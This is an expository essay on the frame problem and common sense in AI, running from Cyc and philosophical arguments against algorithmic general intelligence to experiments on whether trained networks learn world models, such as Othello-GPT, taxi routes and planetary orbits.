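In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the largest attempt to write common sense by hand. Cyc was meant to hold the everyday knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out because their readers already have it, such as the fact that people who have died stay dead. Trained staff entered this knowledge in a formal language, and an inference program drew conclusions from it. Like Minsky and Papert, Lenat hoped that a machine with enough hand-written knowledge would begin to learn the rest by reading.

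By outside estimates, Cyc took some 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million over four decades, and grew to about 30 million assertions. That is at least 30 times as many statements as Minsky and Papert had thought sufficient, although a Cyc assertion may contain less than one of their statements. Lenat's company sold the system to businesses and government agencies for specialised uses. Cyc never came to learn mainly on its own, and *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls its results "rather unimpressive" for the resources spent on it.

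Cyc's failure is strong evidence against Minsky and Papert's estimate, but it doesn't prove Bar-Hillel's claim that the number of facts is infinite. A project can also stall because its facts are too hard to use. Each new assertion gives an inference program more to combine, so adding facts can make Hamlet's problem worse.

### Open-endedness or hand-writing?

The *m* × *n* statements arise even in a blocks world where every object and action is listed, so open-endedness does not cause them. Better notation removed most of them. SHRDLU also shows that hand-written knowledge can work very well as long as the domain stays closed.

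The telephone plan has endless exceptions because the world is open-ended. People cannot list them all either, but a person dials anyway and reconsiders if nobody answers. The hand-written program had more trouble with the exceptions because it was supposed to prove in advance that its plan would work.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried removing the written description. From the mid-1980s he built robots that kept checking their sensors and stored no internal account of the room, so they had no facts to update when somebody moved a chair. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but objected that the robots responded only to a few fixed features and could not learn that something new had become important.

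Cyc combined an open-ended domain with hand-written knowledge, so its failure alone does not show which of the two caused it. Language models deal with the same open-ended subject matter but learn it from text, and the best now match professional translators in many widely used languages. Much of Cyc's trouble must therefore have come from entering and retrieving knowledge by hand. However, language models also had far more computing power and text than anyone could have used in 1984, so the comparison does not show that a learned system would have done better at the time.

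### Whether learned models still have the problem

A language model contains no statements about what stays the same. It also does roughly the same amount of calculation for each word, however many facts it could state, so it cannot get stuck proving trivial consequences before it acts, as Dennett's second robot did.

The model picks out what matters in a text with a mechanism called attention. It gives every earlier piece of the text a score *x* and then a weight, which is e^*x* divided by the sum of e^*x* over all the pieces. In a much simplified example, a model is predicting what happens when the robot pulls the wagon. The sentence about the bomb scores 4, and two sentences about the walls and the door score 0. The bomb gets a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 2), or about 96%. Training adjusted the scores because doing so improved the model's predictions, without anyone writing a rule that bombs matter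 more than wall colours.

The difficulty can return when there are many more irrelevant sentences. With 1,000 of them instead of two, the same formula gives the bomb a weight of only about 5%, and the model would have to score the bomb at about 10 to bring the weight back to 96%. Real models combine many such calculations and can learn to make sharp distinctions, but whether they have learned the right ones for an unfamiliar situation depends on how well they generalise.

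Dreyfus and Dreyfus expected this in 1988. They argued that a network has to treat new cases as the same type as old ones, and that any set of examples fits many possible types. If the designer narrows the choice, the network has only the designer's common sense for that context. If nobody does, it may generalise in ways that people find bizarre. They suggested that a network might need human desires and a humanlike body to share the human sense of what is reasonable.

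The strongest version of that suggestion is now hard to maintain, because translation systems with no body choose the reasonable meaning in most ordinary texts. The weaker version has some support, since experts can still find sentences that the leading models mistranslate, and models could solve some Winograd schemas through unintended clues.

Hamlet's problem has also returned as a practical one. Since late 2024, leading models have written out long chains of reasoning before answering hard questions, and their developers have to train them to stop at a sensible point. A model that stops too early can miss the equivalent of Dennett's bomb, and one that goes on too long wastes time and money. Dennett's robots failed completely, but today's models succeed to varying degrees, which developers can measure and improve.

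Written test questions leave out part of the original difficulty. The writer of a puzzle about a wagon, a battery and a bomb has already picked three relevant objects out of everything in the room. A system that works for days in a real setting has to work out what is relevant itself, and notice when a fact it set aside earlier starts to matter.

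## Arguments that no algorithm can handle an open world

Bar-Hillel's argument and most of Dreyfus's concerned programs whose knowledge people had written by hand. Three newer arguments also cover learned models. Each concludes that no algorithm (a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out) will amount to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities. All three are strong forms of the encoding objection, but they give different reasons why an incomplete encoding would rule out AGI.

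### The algorithm's small world

The biologist Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, builds on Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. His argument has five steps:

1. An algorithm's world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on.
2. Every problem in that world is well-defined. It has a starting state, a target state and a finite set of computations that might connect them.
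3. Most problems in the open world are ill-defined, so someone has to work out which facts matter before trying to solve them.
4. An algorithm cannot do this preliminary work. Choosing what matters would be a further problem that needs its own well-defined set of options, and so on without end.
5. General intelligence includes this work, so no algorithm can have it.

Step 1 is true in one sense. A language model receives only strings of symbols from a fixed list, and predicting the next symbol is a well-defined problem. But the strings can describe anything a person can write about. If a shopkeeper types that her sales have fallen and she doesn't know why, her problem is ill-defined, but the model's answer may still help her.

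Jaeger also writes that nothing in an algorithm's world is hidden from it. This is true of the numbers it stores but not of the things they describe. A program with a camera has every pixel in the image but cannot see behind a closed door. Jaeger answers that a robot's sensors work only through an interface that people supplied, but the people who installed the camera did not decide what would pass in front of it.

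Step 4 resembles Dreyfus's objection to Minsky's frames and has the same gap. Jaeger says that even a bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins, because it has evolved mechanisms to do so. Those mechanisms evolved without any bacterium having to define the problem, because bacteria that responded to the wrong chemicals left fewer descendants. Training can end the regress in a similar way, by strengthening whatever responses reduce the error, without a prior list of what matters. Jaeger objects that people choose the data and the measure of error. They do, but this explains only where the machine's standard of success comes from and does not show that the machine will fail to meet it.

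### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer a living thing. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. Their main example is an engine block, which normally drives a car. People can also use one as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. The argument runs:

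1. General intelligence includes finding new uses for things, as when someone stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, and nobody can deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only deduce conclusions from the categories its makers gave it.
4. Therefore it cannot find a use that those categories do not already imply.
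5. Therefore no algorithm has general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. It might also push the block to the left. They argue that the robot cannot know that only the first discovery is useful. They add that no measure would show the robot getting closer before the nut breaks, so it could succeed only by luck.

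Step 2 is plausible, but step 3 is much weaker than the argument requires. Roli and colleagues grant that a planning program could find the solution if it had three pieces of information: the engine block has hard, sharp corners, coconuts are breakable, and hitting a breakable thing against a hard, sharp corner breaks it. None of these is about cracking coconuts on engine blocks. Given 1,000 objects with hard, sharp corners and 1,000 breakable ones, the program would need only 2,000 facts and one rule to cover a million pairs, most of which nobody has considered, so a machine can find uses that nobody listed.

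The three authors answer that a use the program can derive in this way is not new. By that standard, a person who already knows about hard corners and brittle shells discovers nothing new when she cracks the coconut. The claim that machines never find new uses is then true whatever machines do, so it no longer gives us reason to expect the robot to fail.

Their other comparison is with Lego. Someone can combine the bricks in a vast number of ways, but a person who also has tape and a cutter can make pieces that are on no list. Yet fixed elements can express things nobody foresaw. Writers have used the 26 letters of the English alphabet to express ideas that the people who settled on those letters never had. A learned model can likewise form new categories out of numbers, as the toy model for "The box was in the pen" did with size.

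Roli and colleagues reply that the categories of such a model are still implicit in its training, and that its designers decide what counts as improvement. They also compare their result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. They point out that number theory is still usable for most problems, and that people can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed, although they will never finish extending it. This comparison supports only the weak encoding objection.

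### The mathematics of complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith published the first edition of their book in 2022. In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, still hold that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and Landgrebe and Smith apply the argument to language models such as ChatGPT. Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, the computer scientist William Rapaport, reviewed the first edition. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning in eight steps, which come down to four:

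1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human mind and brain in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough.
4. Therefore nobody can build AGI.

Two properties make complex systems hard to predict. They are *non-ergodic*, which means that averages over space and time lose information. A long record of dice throws is enough to work out the odds of the next throw, but one remark in a conversation can change everything that follows. Complex systems are also *non-Markovian*, which means that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. An insult from years ago can affect how two people talk today. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no set of past conversations is an adequate sample for training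 a machine to hold new ones. They add that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail, because its errors grow exponentially. Any AI would also have to act in surroundings that complex systems produce, such as human society.

Rapaport first replies that "cannot" may mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems or that nobody ever could. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second and compare it to the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved this by deriving a contradiction, whereas Landgrebe and Smith survey the kinds of model that exist and cite two physicists, Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics was impossible. In the University at Buffalo press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never”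 rule the* (2022), Smith says that the revolution would have to be more significant than the invention of calculus. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also quotes the complex systems textbook that Landgrebe and Smith rely on, which calls such systems "algorithmic".

His second reply concerns step 1. One program *simulates* another if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and *emulates* it if it also goes through the same steps. Two programs that sort lists by different methods simulate each other but don't emulate each other. Rapaport argues that AGI needs only outputs within the human range, so nobody has to copy a brain. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that only a ladder could reach the moon and that no ladder is long enough. Dreyfus mocked optimists with a similar picture, the man in the tree.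 Both comparisons are fair, because the failure of one method is little evidence that others will fail.

Errors that grow exponentially are an obstacle to long forecasts, but a machine that keeps observing its surroundings may not need them. Suppose an error starts at one millimetre and doubles every minute. It reaches about a metre in ten minutes and a kilometre in twenty, so a detailed plan for twenty minutes ahead is worthless. If the machine measures its position again every minute, to within a millimetre, the error never exceeds two millimetres. This works only where feedback arrives in time. A shopkeeper deciding whether to open a second branch may have to wait years for the result.

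### From an incomplete model to poor performance

All three arguments include the probably true claim that no finite description covers everything that can turn up. Step 4 of the encoding objection is the further claim that coping requires a complete description. If no model is complete, every model gets at least one situation wrong, but its performance is inadequate only if it gets too many situations wrong, or important ones. Similarly, no program can solve the halting problem for every case, but, as Rapaport notes, people can still decide whether some programs halt.

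Living things cope without complete models too. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) say that all organisms act on predictive models of their surroundings, and that these models are often wrong. For example, a bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of sugar but does not always find food there. They call a model good if its predictions do not diverge catastrophically from what happens. Machines could also meet this standard without a complete model.

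Models may even need to be incomplete. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model has to ignore most of the world, because anyone who attended to all of it would be unable to act. Landgrebe and Barry Smith want driverless cars to have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". No human driver is that reliable, and Rapaport suggests comparing how many serious accidents driverless cars and human drivers have instead.

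The inference from incomplete to inadequate can still hold in some domains. Suppose a machine earns a shop $100 a day on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day something happens that it was not trained to handle. If its mistake that day costs $1,000, the shop is still $8,900 ahead after the hundred days, but if the mistake costs $20,000, the shop has lost $10,100. The second case is realistic, since Taleb's casino suffered its largest losses from events that its models left out.

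But human managers also face events they did not foresee. Whether people or machines handle them better depends on how often each notices a surprise in time and how much damage each prevents. Researchers can measure both, but none of the three arguments includes these measurements.

### Relevance realization

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and two co-authors proposed the theory of *relevance realization* in 2012. The term means picking out which of a situation's countless features matter to one's goal. For example, a shopkeeper who smells smoke stops thinking about prices. The theory explains this through trade-offs between competing strategies, such as exploring new options versus exploiting familiar ones, and focusing on one thing versus spreading attention over many.

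Vervaeke is also a co-author of the 2024 paper, in which Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully capture the process. They give three main reasons:

- Nobody can state in advance the set of features that might matter.
- The features that matter in different situations have no property in common.
- Treating the choice of features as a search problem leads to the same endless regress as in Jaeger's earlier argument.

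The second reason rules out a definition of relevance, but a learned model does not need one. People recognise chairs without knowing a property all chairs share, and networks learn to sort pictures of chairs from examples. The first reason would be decisive against a program that worked through a prepared list, but a language model's attention mechanism needs no such list and works on text written after its training ended.

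Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic relevance realization, and they call their own case an incompleteness argument. They also acknowledge that earlier accounts, including the one based on trade-offs, treated the process as computation. They object that those accounts take an organism's goals for granted without explaining where they come from.

In September 2026 a group at the University of Washington used the theory to design software. Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, drew three principles from it. A system should judge relevance by the task, revise its judgement as it learns more, and choose a way of organising the information that suits the question. Their program, R3Con, answers questions about collections of documents too large for a language model to read at once:

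1. The model reads each document with the question in mind and notes what the document contributes.
2. It reads each document again, now with its notes on all the others. It does not see its earlier note on the document in question, so a first impression cannot mislead it.
3. It designs a table or other structure for this particular question and fills it in from the documents.
4. It writes and runs small programs to work out the answer from the notes and the structure.

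The group's example is the question of how many people Dracula kills in Bram Stoker's novel while sailing to England and staying there. A newspaper in the story reports an unknown corpse tied to a ship's wheel. This detail looks unimportant until the reader connects it with the ship's log, where the captain writes that he will tie his hands to the wheel. On its second reading, R3Con identified the corpse as the captain. It found all 13 victims, while nine other systems missed deaths aboard the ship.

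Theologitis and colleagues also ran two standard tests, which give stronger evidence than one example chosen by the designers. An AI judge marked the answers. On CorpusQA, whose questions draw on hundreds of documents, R3Con scored 70.6%, compared with 50.8% for the best competing system using the same language model. On Loong, which tests several kinds of reasoning across documents, R3Con scored 37.4% and the competing system 29.0%. Without the two rounds of note-taking, R3Con scored 52.6% on CorpusQA and 24.0% on Loong, so judging relevance accounted for most of its advantage.

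Such results are also possible without the theory. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, scored 70% on CorpusQA with a stronger model and none of these stages, but it cost 3.7 times as much.

Theologitis and colleagues cite the 2024 paper as a source for the theory but do not discuss its claim that the process is not computational. Their results contradict one version of that claim, that an algorithm cannot change what it treats as important. The results do not address another version, because a person supplied the question and the documents were a fixed collection, whereas a shop manager is not given a set of documents that is certain to contain the answer.

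### Mimicry, life and capability

Jaeger calls AI "algorithmic mimicry", partly because of how programs differ from living things. A living cell builds and repairs itself and dies if it stops. In his view, this gives every organism a goal of its own, to stay alive, and makes some things matter to it. A program can sit in storage for years without needing anything, and its goals come from the people who build or use it. Roli and colleagues add that a program's inputs fully determine what it does, while an organism also acts from its own history. A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* answered that a trained model's parameters are such a history.

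Even if Jaeger is right about life, he must also assume that only a being with goals of its own can tell what is relevant before he can conclude that a machine would run a shop badly. But an employee who doesn't care about the shop can still see that a burst pipe matters to its owner. Jaeger could reply that the employee learned what matters by having needs of her own. Experiments could then test whether a machine can learn this another way.

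Roli and colleagues acknowledge that if no test can distinguish a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent, their argument may be "of no practical importance". They answer that their account of agency explains more, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This is a reason to think that organisms differ from machines, but it does not identify any task at which machines must fail.

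What it means to call a success mimicry also depends on the activity. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a program that imitates a translator produces a translation people can use. Rapaport makes the same point about thinking, arguing that because it consists of handling information, an imitation of it can be real thinking.

### Predictions that can be checked

These authors did make claims about capability. Jaeger accepts that algorithms outperform people on well-defined tasks such as chess, Go and long mathematical proofs. He expects them to fail at tasks that require setting goals, using common sense, handling ambiguity or changing the frame of reference. The line between the two kinds of task is not always clear in mathematics. A year earlier, he and his co-authors had written that mathematicians make discoveries through insights that are not algorithmic, so new mathematics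 from a machine would be evidence against their argument.

| Prediction | Made by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation | Landgrebe and Smith | Wrong for ordinary conversation. Rapaport wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did this already, though without understanding |
| Machines will miss puns and answer urgent cries for help with routine questions | Landgrebe and Smith | Single failures cannot settle it, because people fail too; a fair test would compare failure rates |
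| Algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity | Jaeger | Wrong for language; translation systems choose the right meaning in most ordinary texts |
| Algorithms cannot switch frames | Jaeger | Doubtful; R3Con reinterpreted a document in the light of others, but within a task that a person had set |
| A language model will never set its own goals | Jaeger | Partly a matter of definition, since he counts any goal that goes back to a designer or user as external |
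| A robot cannot work out how to crack a coconut on an engine block | Roli and colleagues | Needs a test with other objects, because the solution has been public since 2022 |
| AI will not surpass human intelligence, "not by 2025, not ever" | University at Buffalo, on the book | Right about 2025; the rest is open |
| If anyone creates AGI, it will come from a biological laboratory | Jaeger | Open |

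The predictions that fared worst concern language, where learned models had the most examples to train on. Those still open mostly concern choosing goals and acting in the physical world. Jaeger has since emphasized the choice of goals more. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), a podcast episode from July, he discussed the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between living things and AI. A test of that ability would have to give a machine a broad aim, such as keeping a business running, and leave it to find the problems itself.

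## What trained networks represent: Othello, taxi routes and orbits

A language model can learn from text alone that a toy box goes in a playpen and not in a writing pen. It may have learned only associations between words, or it may also have learned a *world model*, an internal representation that lets a system predict what follows from an action. A world model should keep working in unfamiliar situations that obey the same rules, where associations may fail because the surface pattern has changed.

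Researchers usually test this in small closed domains, where they know the correct model. Some programs, such as Google DeepMind's MuZero, have a part designed to learn a world model, but the networks in the experiments on Othello, taxi routes and orbits were trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and a disc can change colour many times.

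Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "D3, C5", and the network had to predict the next one. They didn't give it the rules, or even the information that D3 is next to D4. The network's dimensions imply about 25 million parameters, while some language models from 2024 had nearly 3,000 times as many.

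On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that open at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

They then looked for information about the board inside the network using a *probe*, a small classifier used to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. This probe classified each square as empty, black or white. It was wrong for 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same method on an untrained network. The information about the board must therefore have come largely from training.

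A probe can still find information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers until the probe read one square differently, then let the network continue its computation. Across 1,000 positions, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 0.12 moves after the edit, compared with 2.68 before it. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These are better evidence of a world model, because such positions could not have appeared in the network's training data.

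A simpler kind of probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, had failed on more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that it works well if the categories are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This coding suits the game because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players. Researchers can evidently miss a representation by looking for the wrong categories. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that even single-layer networks represent the board in this simple form, though less strongly than deeper ones.

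Similar probes work on language models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and Tegmark could read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the internal numbers of Llama-2, a model from Meta. This is weaker evidence of a world model, because a network can represent where a city is without being able to predict the effects of any action there.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

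Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that predicting legal moves is too easy a test. They imagined a grid with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, in which players drop discs until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

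For a harder test, the researchers used the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes, computed after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. The first network had 89 million parameters and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

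All three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time for pairs of places they had not seen together in training. The first found the shortest route in 97% of cases. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

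| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of replacement at each step, roughly a third of them would include a replaced turn. About a third failed, which suggests that one replaced turn was usually enough to make a route fail. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the training data had no examples of recovering from one, whereas random wandering would have provided many.

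The amount of training data may explain part of the difference, since the network trained on wandering had nearly three times as much as the one trained on noisy shortest routes. Network size does not explain it, because the two networks were equally large.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether each network had a coherent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both. The wandering network scored 0.50 out of 1 on this test, and the others scored 0.10 or less. The map the researchers drew from the wandering network's routes included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

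They concluded that incoherent maps make networks fragile, which was true of the two trained on shortest routes. But the network trained on wandering routes also had a wrong map, and it still reached the destination 97% of the time when half its turns were at risk of replacement. In a separate test, it was nearly perfect at telling apart situations that allow different continuations. Its success at navigating with a wrong map counts against step 4 of the encoding objection, that coping requires a complete encoding, even though Manhattan's street grid is a closed domain.

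The same tests gave a similar result for Othello. Li and colleagues had trained one network on random games and another on championship games. The first did well and coped when Vafa and colleagues forced it to make unusual moves, but the second failed at once. This may be because expert games contain few bad moves to learn from, although the second network also trained on far fewer games, about 140,000.

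### Orbits with and without gravity

Early in the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

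Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newtonian mechanics. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² (a measure of fit where 1 is the maximum) above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. Those examples should have been enough if the network had represented the masses and distances that determine the force.

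The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used symbolic regression to search for a formula that matched them, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of the formulas was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search of its predictions found Newton's law every time.

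In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the network therefore represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. After training, it had recovered the layout of space only roughly, but it needed accurate distances to work out the force.

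Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary numbers instead. At first this made long predictions worse, because small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They solved this by adding random errors to the positions during training, so the networks learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs.

They then varied how many past positions a network could see. With 100, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the force was almost perfect (0.999) and the ellipse less so. A standard approximation shows why two positions lead to the force:

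next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that is given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute the acceleration, which gives the force.

So a network without Newton's law may still have a world model, here one like Kepler's. The Kepler-like networks made better long predictions, because fitting a curve to many points evens out the noise. But Liu and colleagues expect only the Newton-like ones to handle situations very different from the training data. They have not shown this, since their evidence that these networks represent the force comes from probes. Their simulations were also simpler, with the same strength of gravity throughout. And they chose a window of two positions because they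 already knew how Newton's mechanics works.

### Tests on larger models

The networks in these experiments had at most 1.5 billion parameters and learned from one kind of data. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) used Google's Gemma 2, a general language model with 9 billion parameters, in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They trained it further to write plans in two simple domains, one of them a world of blocks much like SHRDLU's. The basic version of this training included a goal, a starting position and a list of valid actions, but no description of the positions in between.

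Probes could nevertheless read from it whether an action was valid and whether some facts, though not all, were true partway through a plan. This is relevant to the frame problem because nobody had written down what each action leaves unchanged. As with the taxi routes, training on random walks generally produced a more accurate world model than training on optimal plans. Sometimes the model's internal numbers separated valid from invalid actions even though its output probabilities did not, so a model can represent a fact without using it well.

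Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of their orbit test on three leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size at the rest. The instructions mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

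Unlike the small network, these models had been trained on a great deal of physics text. They probably failed to recognise that a law described in that text applied to an unlabelled column of numbers. The test covered only five solar systems, so it shows little about how often this happens. It also shows nothing about the stronger models of late 2026.

More recent evidence comes from tests of *state tracking*, which means following a situation as it changes. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that small or old models such as GPT-3.5 performed much worse after only two changes. Larger and newer models such as GPT-4o held up better, especially when they wrote out their reasoning.

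In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced StateBench, a benchmark with four levels of difficulty and up to 64,000 changes. At the first level, a variable gets a value once and keeps it. At the second it can get a new value, at the third a value calculated from its old one (such as *x* + 5), and at the fourth the value of another variable. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels. On the third and fourth, they got much worse as the sequences grew longer, and their scores fell to nearly zero on the hardest problems.

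A short program can solve all of these problems exactly. A model that can write and run code could therefore avoid much of this weakness when the changes are as clearly defined as in StateBench.

### When an agent must have a world model

Rodney Brooks built robots without a stored description of the world because he thought the world could serve as its own model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this approach has a limit. The theorem concerns *agents*, meaning systems that receive a goal and choose actions. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone who can observe its choices can use them to work out how its environment behaves.

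The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states, and at least two actions are available.
- The agent can see the current state in full.
- The chances of moving from one state to another never change.
- Some series of actions leads from any state to any other.

The agent must also be competent. For every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance, where *δ* is its failure rate. Let *P* be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The probability recovered from the agent's choices then differs from *P* by at most

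√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two goals that cannot both come true. Suppose a robot sometimes manages to open a sticky door. For its next 100 attempts, it can aim for the door to open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If it chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 69 and "at most *k*" from 70 onwards, the door must open on about 70% of attempts. A less competent robot may switch at a slightly wrong number, but the mistake matters less with more attempts.

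If an outcome has a probability of 50% and the agent fails 10% of the time, the maximum error is about 7.5 percentage points when *n* is 101 and 2.4 when *n* is 1,001. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.1% and *n* is 101, the maximum error is about 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the standard with almost no information about rare events.

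Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Brooks's approach may therefore work for simple reactions but not for a broad range of long tasks, at least in environments of this kind.

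Almost all the assumptions are closed-world conditions. A finite set of states excludes anything nobody listed, and fixed probabilities mean that the way the world works does not change. The agent can see everything relevant, and someone gives it clearly defined goals. Because it can get from any state to any other, no mistake is final, whereas a shopkeeper who goes bankrupt may never reopen. The theorem therefore proves nothing directly about shops. It also shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses a world model to plan.

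The theorem supports step 4 of the encoding objection less than it first seems to. It makes broad competence depend on an accurate model, but that model can contain errors and omit rare events. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement further. It proves a related theorem, that agents able to carry out a set of basic instructions, such as picking up a block, must have a *partial* world model, which predicts the effects of only some actions in some situations. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, planning with a partial model earned higher scores than planning with a full one, because the program wasted less of its search on actions that would not work.

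Richens and colleagues write that the openness and unpredictability of the real world, along with limited data, restrict how accurate any model of it can be. An agent can guarantee success at long tasks only in domains where it can feasibly learn an accurate model. Elsewhere it must keep learning while it acts, and it can learn only as fast as the world responds. This argument applies to "any agent, natural or artificial", so it gives no reason to expect machines in particular to fail.

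### What can replace a complete description

A learner with an incomplete model has to rely on the world being regular in some way. In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert published the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that no learning method beats another on unseen cases when averaged equally over every pattern that could have produced the data. For example, suppose a learner has seen a lamp on for ten days in a row and has to predict day 11. Two patterns fit what it has seen, one with the lamp on that day and one with it off. If both are equally likely, neither prediction is better than the other.

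The theorems imply only that a learner needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others, that suits the domain. People sometimes take them as proof that general AI is impossible, but they leave open whether one bias could suit most of the domains people care about. Most of the patterns they average over look like random noise, while lamps, planets and sentences follow rules. The theorems also apply as much to chess as to shopkeeping, and as much to people as to machines, so they support neither objection. In the orbit experiments, limiting a network's input to two positions was an inductive bias, and it changed which regularity the network learned.

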